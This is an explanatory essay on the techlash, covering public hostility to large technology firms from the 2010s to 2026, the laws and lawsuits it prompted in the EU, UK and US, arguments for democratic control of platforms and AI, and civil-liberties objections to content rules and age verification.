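# The techlash: public hostility to large technology firms and its effect on the regulation of AI and online platforms

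## What the techlash is and how it began

The techlash is widespread public and political hostility to the largest technology firms. Its targets are Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft, and more recently TikTok, X and the leading artificial intelligence companies. It began in the 2010s with complaints about the wealth of the founders. The complaints then shifted to the handling of personal data, later to monopoly and the effects of social media on children, and by 2026 to AI and its data centers. Governments on several continents have responded with laws, fines and lawsuits. Some observers think elected governments are years late in bringing these firms under control. Others fear that the remedies give governments dangerous power over speech and privacy, and still others think the backlash is exaggerated or aimed at the wrong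 target.

### The word

"Techlash" joins "technology" to "backlash". Oxford Languages, in *Word of the Year 2018* (2018), traced it to the title of a November 2013 article in The Economist. Adrian Wooldridge, a columnist at the magazine, wrote the article, *The coming tech-lash* (2013). It opened with the wedding of Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, whose 364 guests wore Tolkien costumes, and predicted that 2014 would bring a revolt against the "sovereigns of cyberspace". Wooldridge's complaints were mostly about money. He wrote that founders kept more control of their companies than any oil investor could, that the firms employed few people for their size, and that they took public subsidies while avoiding taxes. He also criticized them for handing user data to the US National Security Agency. The Living Library's *Techlash* quotes another line from the article, in which the tech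 elite join "bankers and oilmen in public demonology".

The word "techlash" was in use before Wooldridge. O'Toole (2019), in *techlash*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found it in Advertising Age in 2000, where it meant dislike or distrust of all digital things. The target of the hostility later became rich people and then, in Oxford Languages' 2018 definition, the "growing power and influence of large technology companies". The 2018 sense stuck, but the older ones still cause confusion.

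### Where the techlash stops

The techlash is hostility to technology firms in particular, as distinct from a general distrust of large corporations. Anger at big business existed before the techlash, but it did not extend to technology firms. Wooldridge noted that when the Occupy Wall Street protesters turned on the rich in 2011, they made an exception for the people who supplied their iPhones and iPads. In *The great American techlash*, the journalist James Ball (2026) distinguishes the techlash by how much it matters to voters, which political scientists call salience. People also mistrust oil and drug companies, but rarely rank them high among their reasons for voting. The objections also differ, because technology firms have powers that oil companies lack, such as ranking the news and deciding which software may run on a phone.

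Hostility to particular billionaires is harder to separate from the techlash, since Wooldridge's original article was largely about them. A rough test is whether the complaint would survive a change of owner. App developers would resent Apple's commission just as much under a different chief executive, but anger at Elon Musk's role in government would not carry over to a new owner of his companies. The 2024 American law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the country also fails the test, because its whole purpose was to change the owner. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, accordingly attributes the law to national security rather than social concerns.

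The main dispute over the term's scope is whether it includes opposition to technology itself. *A Policymaker's Guide to the "Techlash"* (2019), from ITIF, a think tank that regards the techlash as a threat to growth, called the Oxford definition too narrow. It cited facial recognition, e-scooters and sidewalk delivery robots, which people disliked regardless of who made them. On the other side, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, who had worked in the industry for three decades, welcomed the techlash in *Let's Get Better at Demanding Better from Tech* (2018) and called the choice between loving and hating technology a false one.

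Critics of the techlash often point out that people who are angry at technology firms keep using their products. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026), in *Are we really living through a technology backlash?*, calls the backlash real but shallow for this reason, while granting that work and social life make it hard to opt out. Continued use is good evidence that people are not rebelling against technology, but poor evidence that they are not rebelling against the firms, since they can loathe a company and still use its products.

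Still, ITIF has a point about public attitudes. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff built a scale of anti-technology attitudes and tested it on two samples of Americans. Views of social media, views of AI and unease about modern life formed one general orientation, which predicted both opinions on technology policy and support for contentious action against the companies. Some of the hostility to the firms is therefore hostility to technology itself. The narrow definition is still more useful, because most of the laws that followed regulate how companies behave and only a few ban a technology.

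### Admiration, to about 2015

In 2010 Time magazine chose Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, as its person of the year. Journalists wrote of a "Twitter Revolution" in Iran and a "Facebook Revolution" in Egypt. In 2011 much of the world mourned Steve Jobs of Apple. The critic Evgeny Morozov (2017), in *Silicon Valley has been humbled*, recalled a period when the public sided firmly with technology firms and it was easy to dismiss the occasional doubter as a neo-Luddite.

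Most admirers of the large technology firms were American, while Europeans raised many of the early objections, which concerned privacy, tax and market power. In 2014 the EU's highest court gave people a right to have search engines remove certain results about them, and in 2015 the European Commission formally accused Google of favoring its own shopping service. That July, The Economist's *Empire of the geeks* (2015) still argued that Silicon Valley deserved celebration, but warned that its insularity risked a backlash. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, dates the peak of American admiration to about 2015–16, so Wooldridge correctly predicted the turn in opinion but got the year wrong.

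### Elections and Cambridge Analytica, 2016 to 2018

The American presidential election of 2016 changed the public mood toward large technology firms. Posts and advertisements from Russian sources appeared in the feeds of up to 126 million American Facebook users, according to The New Atlantis, though that figure doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their vote. The magazine also linked mob violence in India, Myanmar and Mexico to false rumors on Facebook and its messaging service, WhatsApp. More grievances followed in 2017. Susan Fowler, a former Uber employee, described a year of sexual harassment that managers had ignored, and London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license. Jamie Bartlett, writing in The Spectator, called the techlash a welcome brake but complained that it was already turning into blind rage against machines.

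In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told The Observer and The New York Times how the firm had obtained Facebook users' data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had offered a personality quiz as an app on Facebook, and roughly 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it, without the friends' consent. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica in breach of Facebook's terms, and the firm used it to build profiles of American voters for political campaigns. Facebook later estimated that the firm may have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the users. Zuckerberg testified in Congress within a month of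 the 2018 reports, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, fined Facebook $5 billion.

The popular account of the Cambridge Analytica scandal claims more than the evidence supports. Oxford Languages wrote in 2018 that campaigns had used the data to influence voters on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries, and that it had used mostly standard methods. Nobody has shown that the profiles changed many votes in America either. The scandal did reveal how Facebook normally worked, because nobody had to break in to get the data. Context's *We've had the backlash against Big Tech. Now what?* describes the affair as the epitome of the techlash and a kind of shorthand for data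 scandals ever since.

### Laws and lawsuits, 2018 to 2024

American and British journalists had driven the scandals. The European Union took the lead in legislating, and by now people were objecting to monopoly and harmful content as well as to the misuse of data. The main laws of the period were these:

- **General Data Protection Regulation** (EU, applied from May 2018): a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data.
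- **News Media Bargaining Code** (Australia, 2021): the government can push platforms into paying news publishers.
- **Personal Information Protection Law** (China, 2021): a privacy law for companies, close to the European model.
- **Digital Services Act**, or DSA (EU, 2022): platforms must deal with illegal content and with risks to users.
- **Digital Markets Act**, or DMA (EU, 2022): the largest platforms must follow competition rules set in advance.
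- **Online Safety Act** (UK, 2023): platforms must protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content.
- **AI Act** (EU, 2024): duties for AI systems, heavier where the risk is greater.

China fits the story badly because the state disciplined its companies without needing a public revolt. The government imposed record fines on internet companies and restricted their share listings abroad, and some of its new rules borrowed from Europe's. But GZERO Media's *A "techlash" is coming this year*, from early 2022, describes officials who thought the companies had grown too powerful and wanted them in line with the state's economic plans.

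The same article described bipartisan momentum in the US Congress for bills on privacy, content moderation and self-preferencing (a platform's promotion of its own products over its rivals'). None passed, and the federal government turned to the courts instead. The Justice Department sued Google and the FTC sued Facebook in 2020, under Donald Trump's first administration. Joe Biden's appointees pursued both cases and also sued Amazon and Apple. Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, became the public face of the effort. In Ball's account, the big cases did not produce results within her term, and the industry emerged more dominant than ever and resentful of the Democrats.

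### Trump and AI, since 2024

On January 30, 2017, as many as 2,000 Google employees walked out over Trump's ban on travelers from seven Muslim-majority countries, and Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, spoke to the crowd. Mike Brock (2026), in *The Thing About Cowardice*, recalls the walkout as a reproach to an industry that had since moved closer to Trump. In October 2026 Brin received a medal from Trump alongside Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the Korean news report *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'* (Kim, 2026).

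Technology executives and Trump had been building ties for two years. Leading executives attended his inauguration in January 2025. Musk and the investor David Sacks took formal posts in the administration, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) described chief executives traveling with Trump to the Middle East and returning with large contracts, after he had repealed Biden's executive order on AI. Five weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Zuckerberg endorsed the president's "Super Intelligence" agenda at the White House, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026).

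Ball says the companies made the bet because they needed Washington to provide permits and electricity for data centers, regulate AI lightly, and help them against a growing number of lawsuits over social media. Krugman adds that the industry had reason to fear regulation because it had lost its old public support. Since the midterms, the same firms have been hedging. OpenAI hired the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, Kim reported, and AI companies have discussed calling data centers "computing campuses".

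AI had meanwhile become the main target. In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, published thirteen years after his first article, Wooldridge (2026) attributed the anger to the speed of the change, the fortunes it makes, and above all the loss of control people feel when software rejects their job applications. He argued that executives had made things worse for themselves by warning of dire consequences and pressing on anyway.

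Wooldridge sees the United States in the lead, and the anger there shows in local restrictions on data centers. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 such restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. There has been opposition outside the West too. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, list protests against AI in India as well as in Britain and France, and a halt to data center building in Thailand. Guadamuz's view that the whole backlash is almost exclusively Western is therefore too strong for this stage.

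They also find it hard to tell what the protesters are against. Placards at the marches show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on the water that chatbots use. People may oppose a data center because they distrust Meta, fear machines, or don't want a warehouse at the end of their road. Only the first reason fits the definition of the techlash, but a count of local restrictions includes opposition for all three.

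### The tools of regulation

Intermediary liability is the set of rules on when a platform (a service that carries what other people post, sell or publish) is legally responsible for what its users post, such as a death threat.

In the United States, the victim of an online threat can sue its author but generally cannot sue the platform for leaving it up. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' words, and it also protects a platform that removes material in good faith. These protections do not cover federal criminal law or copyright.

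In the EU, platforms are protected from liability for users' illegal content only if they don't know about it or act promptly once they do. The Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps that rule and adds procedural requirements. Platforms must offer a way to report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove something. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year what risks their service creates, reduce them, and pay for an outside audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

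Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on platforms' systems. The regulator, Ofcom, looks at whether a platform assessed the risk of threats on its service and took proportionate steps against them, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Any rule that punishes a platform for leaving unlawful posts up also gives it a reason to delete lawful ones when in doubt, which lawyers call collateral censorship.

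The DMA sets competition duties in advance, whereas ordinary antitrust law requires an authority to prove, often over many years, that a company abused its position. The duties apply to companies the DMA calls gatekeepers, which it identifies mainly by their size and number of users. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's. It must let people uninstall the apps that came with their phone, and let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and repeated breaches can lead to a forced sale of part of the business.

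Age assurance is any method of finding out how old a user is. Asking users to type in their birthday is free but doesn't keep anyone out. Software that estimates age from a face scan works better, but its estimates are off by a few years, which matters most for users close to the age limit. Checking an identity document is the most accurate method, but someone then has to handle the document. The Online Safety Act requires strong checks for pornography, and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s depends on the same methods.

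Safety duties on AI developers are the newest tool. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Because the American duties are in state law, the federal government could override them with a national law or order, which is known as federal preemption. Brookings noted in May 2025 that Congress was already considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules.

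## The case for bringing large technology firms under democratic control

On September 16, 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), told the European Parliament that many people see the power of Big Tech as "overwhelming and impossible to roll back". "I disagree," she said. ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026) reports that she proposed keeping children under 13 off social media throughout the EU. She had used nearly the same lines about Big Tech in Copenhagen in May, in her *Keynote address by President von der Leyen at the European Summit*, where she also said, "It is us who decide our rules, not the tech companies."

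The argument behind that sentence goes roughly like this:

1. A few firms hold power over speech, markets and infrastructure that nobody elected them to hold.
2. Users cannot escape this power by choosing another service.
3. The firms have had years to regulate themselves, and have failed.
4. So elected governments may set the rules, and should.

Four camps with little else in common accept the case for democratic control: antimonopoly lawyers, child-safety campaigners, right-wing populists and, outside the United States, advocates of digital sovereignty, who want their countries to control the digital services they depend on. Each camp cares most about a different premise, and they disagree about what the rules should be.

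### Power that nobody voted for

Antimonopoly thinkers start from markets. Lina Khan, the future FTC chair, became known for a 2017 law review article about Amazon. For decades American courts had judged dominant companies mainly by whether they raised prices for consumers. Amazon kept prices low, often at the expense of its profits, and became the marketplace through which its own rivals had to sell. It could see which of their products sold well, bring out its own versions and rank those first. Merchants who objected had no other marketplace of that size to go to. Khan concluded that consumer prices were the wrong measure of Amazon's power, which came from how many businesses depended on it.

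Tom Wheeler, who ran the US Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, compares today's technology executives in his book *Techlash* (2023) to the railroad and oil magnates of the late nineteenth century, who made the rules of the industrial economy until governments began to regulate them. He wants a new federal agency for digital platforms.

The same worry now extends to AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the social media companies "pseudo-governments" and warns that many of the people who ran them now want to make the decisions about AI. The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), started with $140 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly each gave $50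 million of that.

In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), United Nations economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato writes that once hospitals, banks and public offices run on a company's AI models, its decisions about price and access affect the public much as government policy does, and market power becomes "rule-setting power". Fortunato thinks this is new, and that the dominant firms of earlier eras largely left rule-making to governments. Wheeler's history, in which earlier firms also set public rules, is more convincing. American railroads created the country's time zones in 1883, and Congress didn't write them into law until 1918.

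Right-wing populists came to the first premise through disputes over online speech. In January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president. His supporters took this as proof that a handful of executives could silence anyone. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor and no ally of Trump, also objected. Her spokesman said that legislators, not company managers, should set the limits of free speech. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, now speaks of a concentration of "capital, information, and political power without precedent in the American experience". Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the Senate, says much the same about the economy and democracy, and Brookings quotes the two side by side.

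But "pseudo-government" is a loaded term for a company that cannot jail or tax anyone and whose worst punishment is to close an account. Other influential private companies, such as The New York Times, have unelected owners too. The large technology firms also compete fiercely with each other in advertising, cloud computing and AI. If a banned user can post elsewhere and a mistreated merchant can sell elsewhere, they are in a very different position from a citizen facing the state. The first premise, that platforms govern people, therefore depends on the second, that people cannot easily leave them.

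### Why users stay

Economists usually treat the use of a product as evidence that it benefits the user. By that reasoning, TikTok's billion or so users are better off for having it, and its power over them comes only from its popularity. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

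The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A computer drew a random offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it was higher than the student's own minimum, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The researchers then asked how much students would need if the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to quit. Finally, they asked about deactivating every participating student's account at once, including the respondent's own. Students could either ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it.

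| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit if others had offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share choosing the shutdown with no payment | 60% | 46% |

So the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone and would have paid $24 for everybody to leave together. The researchers call this a collective trap, and it has a simple definition. Write *u*(1, *X*) for what a student gets from using the app when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for what the student gets from staying off it. Set the value of a world without the app at zero. The student is trapped when

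*u*(0, *X*) < *u*(1, *X*) < 0

In other words, using the app is worse than a world without it, but being the one person left out is worse still. Consumer benefit is usually measured as the gap between using the app and being left out, which is $55 for TikTok. Since the average user put *u*(1, *X*) at minus $24, being left out must be worth about minus $79, so the $55 mostly reflects avoiding a loss rather than enjoying the app.

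When students were asked why they stayed, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out, ahead of addiction. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, reports research from the University of New South Wales that similarly concludes that a platform doesn't have to addict people if it can make leaving worse than staying. A company can therefore gain users by making life harder for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks out teenagers who don't own an iPhone. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue that regulators should concentrate on such features.

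Students still wanted the $39 shown in the table to give up TikTok when their classmates had an offer to quit too, which suggests that many would like to be among the few who kept it. If a whole campus agreed to quit, each student would be tempted to return. A voluntary pledge would therefore be hard to sustain, which strengthens the case for an enforced rule.

The researchers dealt well with one obvious worry about the experiment, that students were simply venting their dislike of technology companies. They repeated the exercise with Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, and on average users wanted a substantial payment before they would accept everyone's navigation apps being switched off. The experiment has other problems. The mass shutdown never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university reached that share, though students in the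 Instagram group had put the chance at about 45%. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused were probably fonder of the apps. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. When the question was about the whole world, with no money at stake, only 33% of TikTok users wanted TikTok gone.

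The trap is real for many students, but its size is uncertain. A slight majority of the Instagram users in the sample chose to keep the platform on, and they would lose something they value if it were switched off. TikTok's non-users would have paid $65 on average to have other people's accounts switched off, more than its users would have paid, but the experiment does not establish that they are entitled to that.

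The second premise is strongest for social media and for businesses that depend on one platform, and much weaker elsewhere. Social media traps users because the people they want to reach are there, and Khan's merchants are stuck on Amazon because they need its customers. But anyone can try a rival search engine or chatbot within a minute without losing touch with friends. Even social networks can lose their users, as MySpace did after Facebook arrived.

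### The failure of self-regulation

Child-safety campaigners have adopted the third premise. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. He argues that parents, too, are in a collective trap, because a family that takes away one child's phone cuts that child off from friends. He therefore proposes a common rule of no social media before 16. Bereaved parents argue from particular cases, such as that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died in 2017 after viewing large numbers of posts about suicide and self-harm, many of them on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022 a coroner found that such material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

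Campaigners say the companies knew about the harm to children and carried on. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Authorities have accused Facebook, Instagram and TikTok of failing to enforce their own minimum age of 13. Von der Leyen told the Copenhagen audience that the harms were "not accidental" and came from business models that sell children's attention. After her 2025 State of the Union speech, the 5Rights Foundation's *European Commission President recommits to putting children’s online safety above profits* said that she had validated the group's concerns.

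On this view, platforms should therefore face the same rules as other makers of dangerous products. "We do not expect children to design their own seatbelts," von der Leyen said in July, in the European Commission's *Statement by President von der Leyen with the Co-chairs* (2026). Her proposed EU KIDS Act would reverse the burden of proof, so that platforms would have to show they are safe for children, instead of regulators having to show they are dangerous.

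The seatbelt comparison is good rhetoric, but a carmaker can run a crash test and there is no equivalent for a news feed, because the same post about depression may comfort one teenager and harm another. A library could not prove its books safe in this sense either. Some of the supporting figures are also imprecise. In the July statement, von der Leyen said that young Europeans spend four to six hours a day on screens, but screen time includes homework and films. Psychologists still dispute Haidt's causal claim, and several find the effects of social media small or inconsistent.

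The failure of self-regulation also doesn't show that regulation by governments will succeed. The largest platforms have had to assess and reduce risks under the DSA since 2023, and three years later von der Leyen was describing the same harms. Her defenders can answer that enforcement takes time and has now reached TikTok and Meta. But Simeon de Brouwer of EDRi, a European digital rights group, told ABC News that an age limit "merely delays young people's exposure to the risks of online harm" and leaves the business model unchanged. If he is right, the third premise supports stronger rules than those proposed, although von der Leyen has also promised a separate law on addictive design.

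Recent events in the United States support both sides. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen protections for children to resolve a trial over teenage addiction and settle claims by nearly every state. It took a wave of lawsuits to get those protections, as critics of self-regulation would expect. But the states won them through the courts, without a new regulator or a reversed burden of proof.

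Von der Leyen doesn't apply the third premise consistently. She applies it to social media companies, which must prove that they are safe, but not to AI companies, which she only invites to talk. The European Commission's summary of her speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists a plan to bring the leading AI companies together and discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most advanced models improve. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied this language almost wholesale from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

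### Who gets to decide

Outside the United States, the executives who hold this power are foreign as well as unelected. Amid American threats over European fines, the Washington Examiner's *EU defends tech rules as Trump threatens retaliation* quoted von der Leyen's 2025 speech: "Europe will always decide for itself." In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month, until the company obeyed its orders and appointed a legal representative in the country. Supporters of digital sovereignty regard such enforcement as an ordinary part of having laws.

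Hostility to technology firms is sometimes stronger than the argument for a particular measure. After the 2026 speech, Manfred Weber, who leads the largest group in the European Parliament, proposed letting people switch off the algorithms that choose what they see. He said Elon Musk would not like it, "but probably that is a reason for doing it". The proposal may well be sensible, but Musk's dislike of it is a poor reason to make it law.

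Europe faces a harder problem in trying to govern technology it does not own. In his Social Europe article, Fortunato points out that the EU leads the world in digital regulation but depends on outside providers for the core infrastructure of AI. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that Europe takes digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but has not reduced its dependence. A proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would try to triple the EU's computing capacity. In 2025 the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence, but a year later von der Leyen said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it.

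Her critics doubt the EU's willingness to regulate Big Tech as much as its ability to do so. Keating (2026), in *State of the Union*, noted that she defended the EU's right to make its own laws on Big Tech without naming the United States, which threatens to punish the EU for those laws. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the Commission of praising guardrails while working with the industry to loosen the EU's digital rules. Neither critic's argument disputes that governments should set the rules, but both suggest that a government can have the formal power to set them and still let the companies shape the result.

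Another objection is that some of those who regulate these firms are not directly elected, including the judge who blocked X in Brazil and the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. Supporters reasonably reply that voters can replace the politicians who appoint regulators and write their powers, whereas nobody can vote Mark Zuckerberg out at Meta because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

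The argument for democratic control is harder to apply in the United States. Americans elected Trump, and his administration favors light regulation of AI. If the principle is that elected governments decide, then a decision to leave the companies mostly alone is democratic control too. The argument establishes only who may make the rules, so anyone who wants particular rules needs further arguments for them. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *The US midterms were a referendum on Big Tech* treats the November 2026 elections as a mandate and concludes that governments must now act. But voters in a congressional election choose between candidates with positions on dozens of subjects, so the result can't be read as an answer to one question.

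### Where the camps conflict

The deepest conflict is over whether platforms should take down more speech or less. Haidt's readers and the bereaved parents want less harmful material in front of children, and European regulators want illegal content gone quickly. Right-wing populists want platforms to stop removing conservative opinions. A 2021 Texas law forbade the largest platforms to remove posts because of their viewpoint. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2024, Justice Elena Kagan listed the kinds of posts that platforms remove and that such a law might force them to keep, including posts that encourage teenage suicide. The court sent the case back to a lower court, but the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in a feed.

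Hawley has argued both sides of this. In 2019 he proposed that large platforms should lose their protection under Section 230 unless they proved they moderated posts without political bias. At a Senate hearing in January 2024 he pressed Zuckerberg to apologize to the families sitting behind him, whose children had died, and Zuckerberg stood up and did so. These positions are compatible if one can separate political opinions from material that harms children, but people disagree about which is which on subjects such as gender and vaccines.

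This may be why the camps cooperate best on measures that avoid judging individual posts, such as age limits or restrictions on autoplay. It also shapes how politicians talk. For *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic strategists who want their party to campaign against Big Tech before Hawley and other Republicans claim the issue. One of them, Alyssa Cass, accused AI oligarchs of wanting to "colonize our kids' brains", raise electricity bills and destroy jobs, but did not list content moderation among her complaints.

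A second disagreement is over which institutions should exercise control. For Fortunato, democratic control means independent courts and expert regulators, and he thinks populists and large technology firms share an interest in weakening both. Many populists regard these bodies as part of the unelected elite they ran against. An alliance between populists and critics like Fortunato can agree that Zuckerberg has too much power but break up over who should take it from him.

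Child-safety campaigners also disagree about whether to ban under-16s from social media. Ian Russell, Molly's father, has opposed a blanket ban and prefers tougher enforcement of safety duties, whereas Haidt wants the age limit.

Antimonopoly thinkers also have reason to worry about rules written to protect children. Age checks and risk assessments cost money, and Meta can afford them more easily than a start-up can, so these rules may shield Meta from competitors. But competition would do little for the students in Bursztyn's experiment, who were stuck on TikTok because their friends were there. If their friends all moved to a rival app, they would have to follow.

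## The civil-liberties case against giving governments more power over the internet

Civil-liberties groups distrust large technology firms about as much as campaigners for democratic control do. But they oppose many proposed remedies, because these often leave a firm as powerful as before and give a government a way to use that power. A platform that knows who its users are and can delete anything they write is useful to interior ministers as well as advertisers.

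The best-known American groups are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups across Europe. Article 19, a London-based free-expression group, and Access Now, which campaigns against internet shutdowns, both work on several continents.

EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* (2026) calls age-restriction laws "a harmful censorship regime masquerading as an online safety measure". The phrase implies bad faith, but the civil-liberties argument doesn't depend on it. Even honest legislators can pass a law that gives companies a reason to delete lawful speech, or that creates tools a less honest government could later misuse.

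### Why platforms delete lawful posts

Suppose a user reports a post that accuses a mayor of taking bribes. The post is lawful if the accusation is true but may be defamatory if it is false, and the platform has no easy way to find out which. Suppose also that the post would earn the platform €1 from advertising, and that the law fines the platform €1,000 for each unlawful post it leaves up after a report but nothing for each lawful post it removes.

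Write *p* for the chance that the post is unlawful, *F* for the fine and *v* for what the post earns. Leaving it up costs the platform an expected *pF*, and removing it costs *v*. So the platform removes the post when

*p* > *v* / *F*

which here means any post with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unlawful. Given 1,000 reported posts, each 5% likely to be unlawful, the platform can keep them all and expect €50,000 in fines, or delete them all and lose €1,000. It deletes them all, and about 950 of them were lawful. No official asked for that. The authors and readers bear the loss, which never appears in the company's accounts.

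A penalty for wrongful removal would lead platforms to remove fewer posts. If deleting a lawful post costs the platform *c*, it removes a post only when *p* > (*v* + *c*) / (*F* + *c*). With *c* also at €1,000, the threshold rises to just over one half. Few laws include such a penalty. Section 230 protects American platforms that remove posts in good faith. The DSA adds a modest cost by requiring platforms to give reasons and hear appeals.

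The example overstates the danger from the main European laws, because the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act mostly punish bad systems rather than single mistakes, and a platform that deletes too much will annoy its users. The incentive to delete too much is strongest where the forbidden category is vague, because nobody can be confident that a post is safe. Texas's HB 18 would have made platforms keep several categories of material from minors, but a federal appeals court has kept that duty blocked. NetChoice, a trade association that challenged the law, said the categories were broad, vaguely defined and full of lawful speech. Its members, which include Google, Meta and TikTok, would also have had to pay for the filtering.

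Age rules can have the same effect without mentioning content. A site that faces penalties for showing something to a minor can check everyone's age or remove the material for everyone. According to EFF, platforms have already blocked or censored material in response to such laws, including LGBTQ resources, reproductive health information and global news.

The same fine also burdens small companies more than large ones. An Ohio law requires social media sites to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account, and a site that ignored it for a full year could owe about $3 million. The lead opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a federal appeal over that law, cites an estimate that six large platforms together earn $11 billion a year from advertising to American minors. A $3 million fine would be negligible for Meta but might force a small blogging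 site such as Dreamwidth to close.

### Checking the adults to find the children

FIRE argues in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, its summary of the case, that Ohio's law in practice makes every adult prove their age, even though it places no requirements on adults, because a platform can't know which users need a parent's consent until it knows how old they all are. EDRi's *Why age verification misses the mark and puts everyone at risk* describes a system in which all users count as underage until they prove otherwise.

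Some adults cannot prove their age online, as age-verification laws require. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) estimates that millions of Americans lack valid government ID. Others could prove their age but would rather not, including whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent former partner. A bartender looks at a driver's license and hands it back, whereas a website receives a copy, and the customer cannot confirm that anyone has deleted it. Even if nobody misuses the copy, people will read and write less freely if they fear that somebody might.

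The European Commission's answer is an app that proves a user's age without revealing a name. Its design works roughly like this:

1. The user proves their age once, with a state identity document, to an organization that issues credentials.
2. The issuer puts a batch of single-use age credentials on the user's phone.
3. The phone gives a different credential to each website.

Two websites that compare their records can't tell that they have the same visitor. But every credential contains unique numbers, and the issuer can keep a list of which numbers went to whom. If a website gives a credential back to the issuer, voluntarily or under a court order, the issuer can identify the visitor. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a valid credential for someone above the age limit, without showing the credential.

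According to EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, the European Commission's design requires credentials to be issued in batches but makes zero-knowledge proofs optional. It also lets issuers keep permanent records and recommends that the same organization issue the credentials and supply the app. Within hours of the app's launch in April 2026, news broke that someone had hacked it (EDRi, 2026).

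The Commission could fix most of these faults by making the proofs compulsory and forbidding the records. EDRi replies that network logs and the app's own servers could still reveal people's identities. It cites a warning from 438 security and privacy researchers that if the authority in charge can link the data, a hacker, a court or a malicious official will eventually cause it to be linked. That is a good reason to audit the whole system, but it doesn't show that a safe one is impossible.

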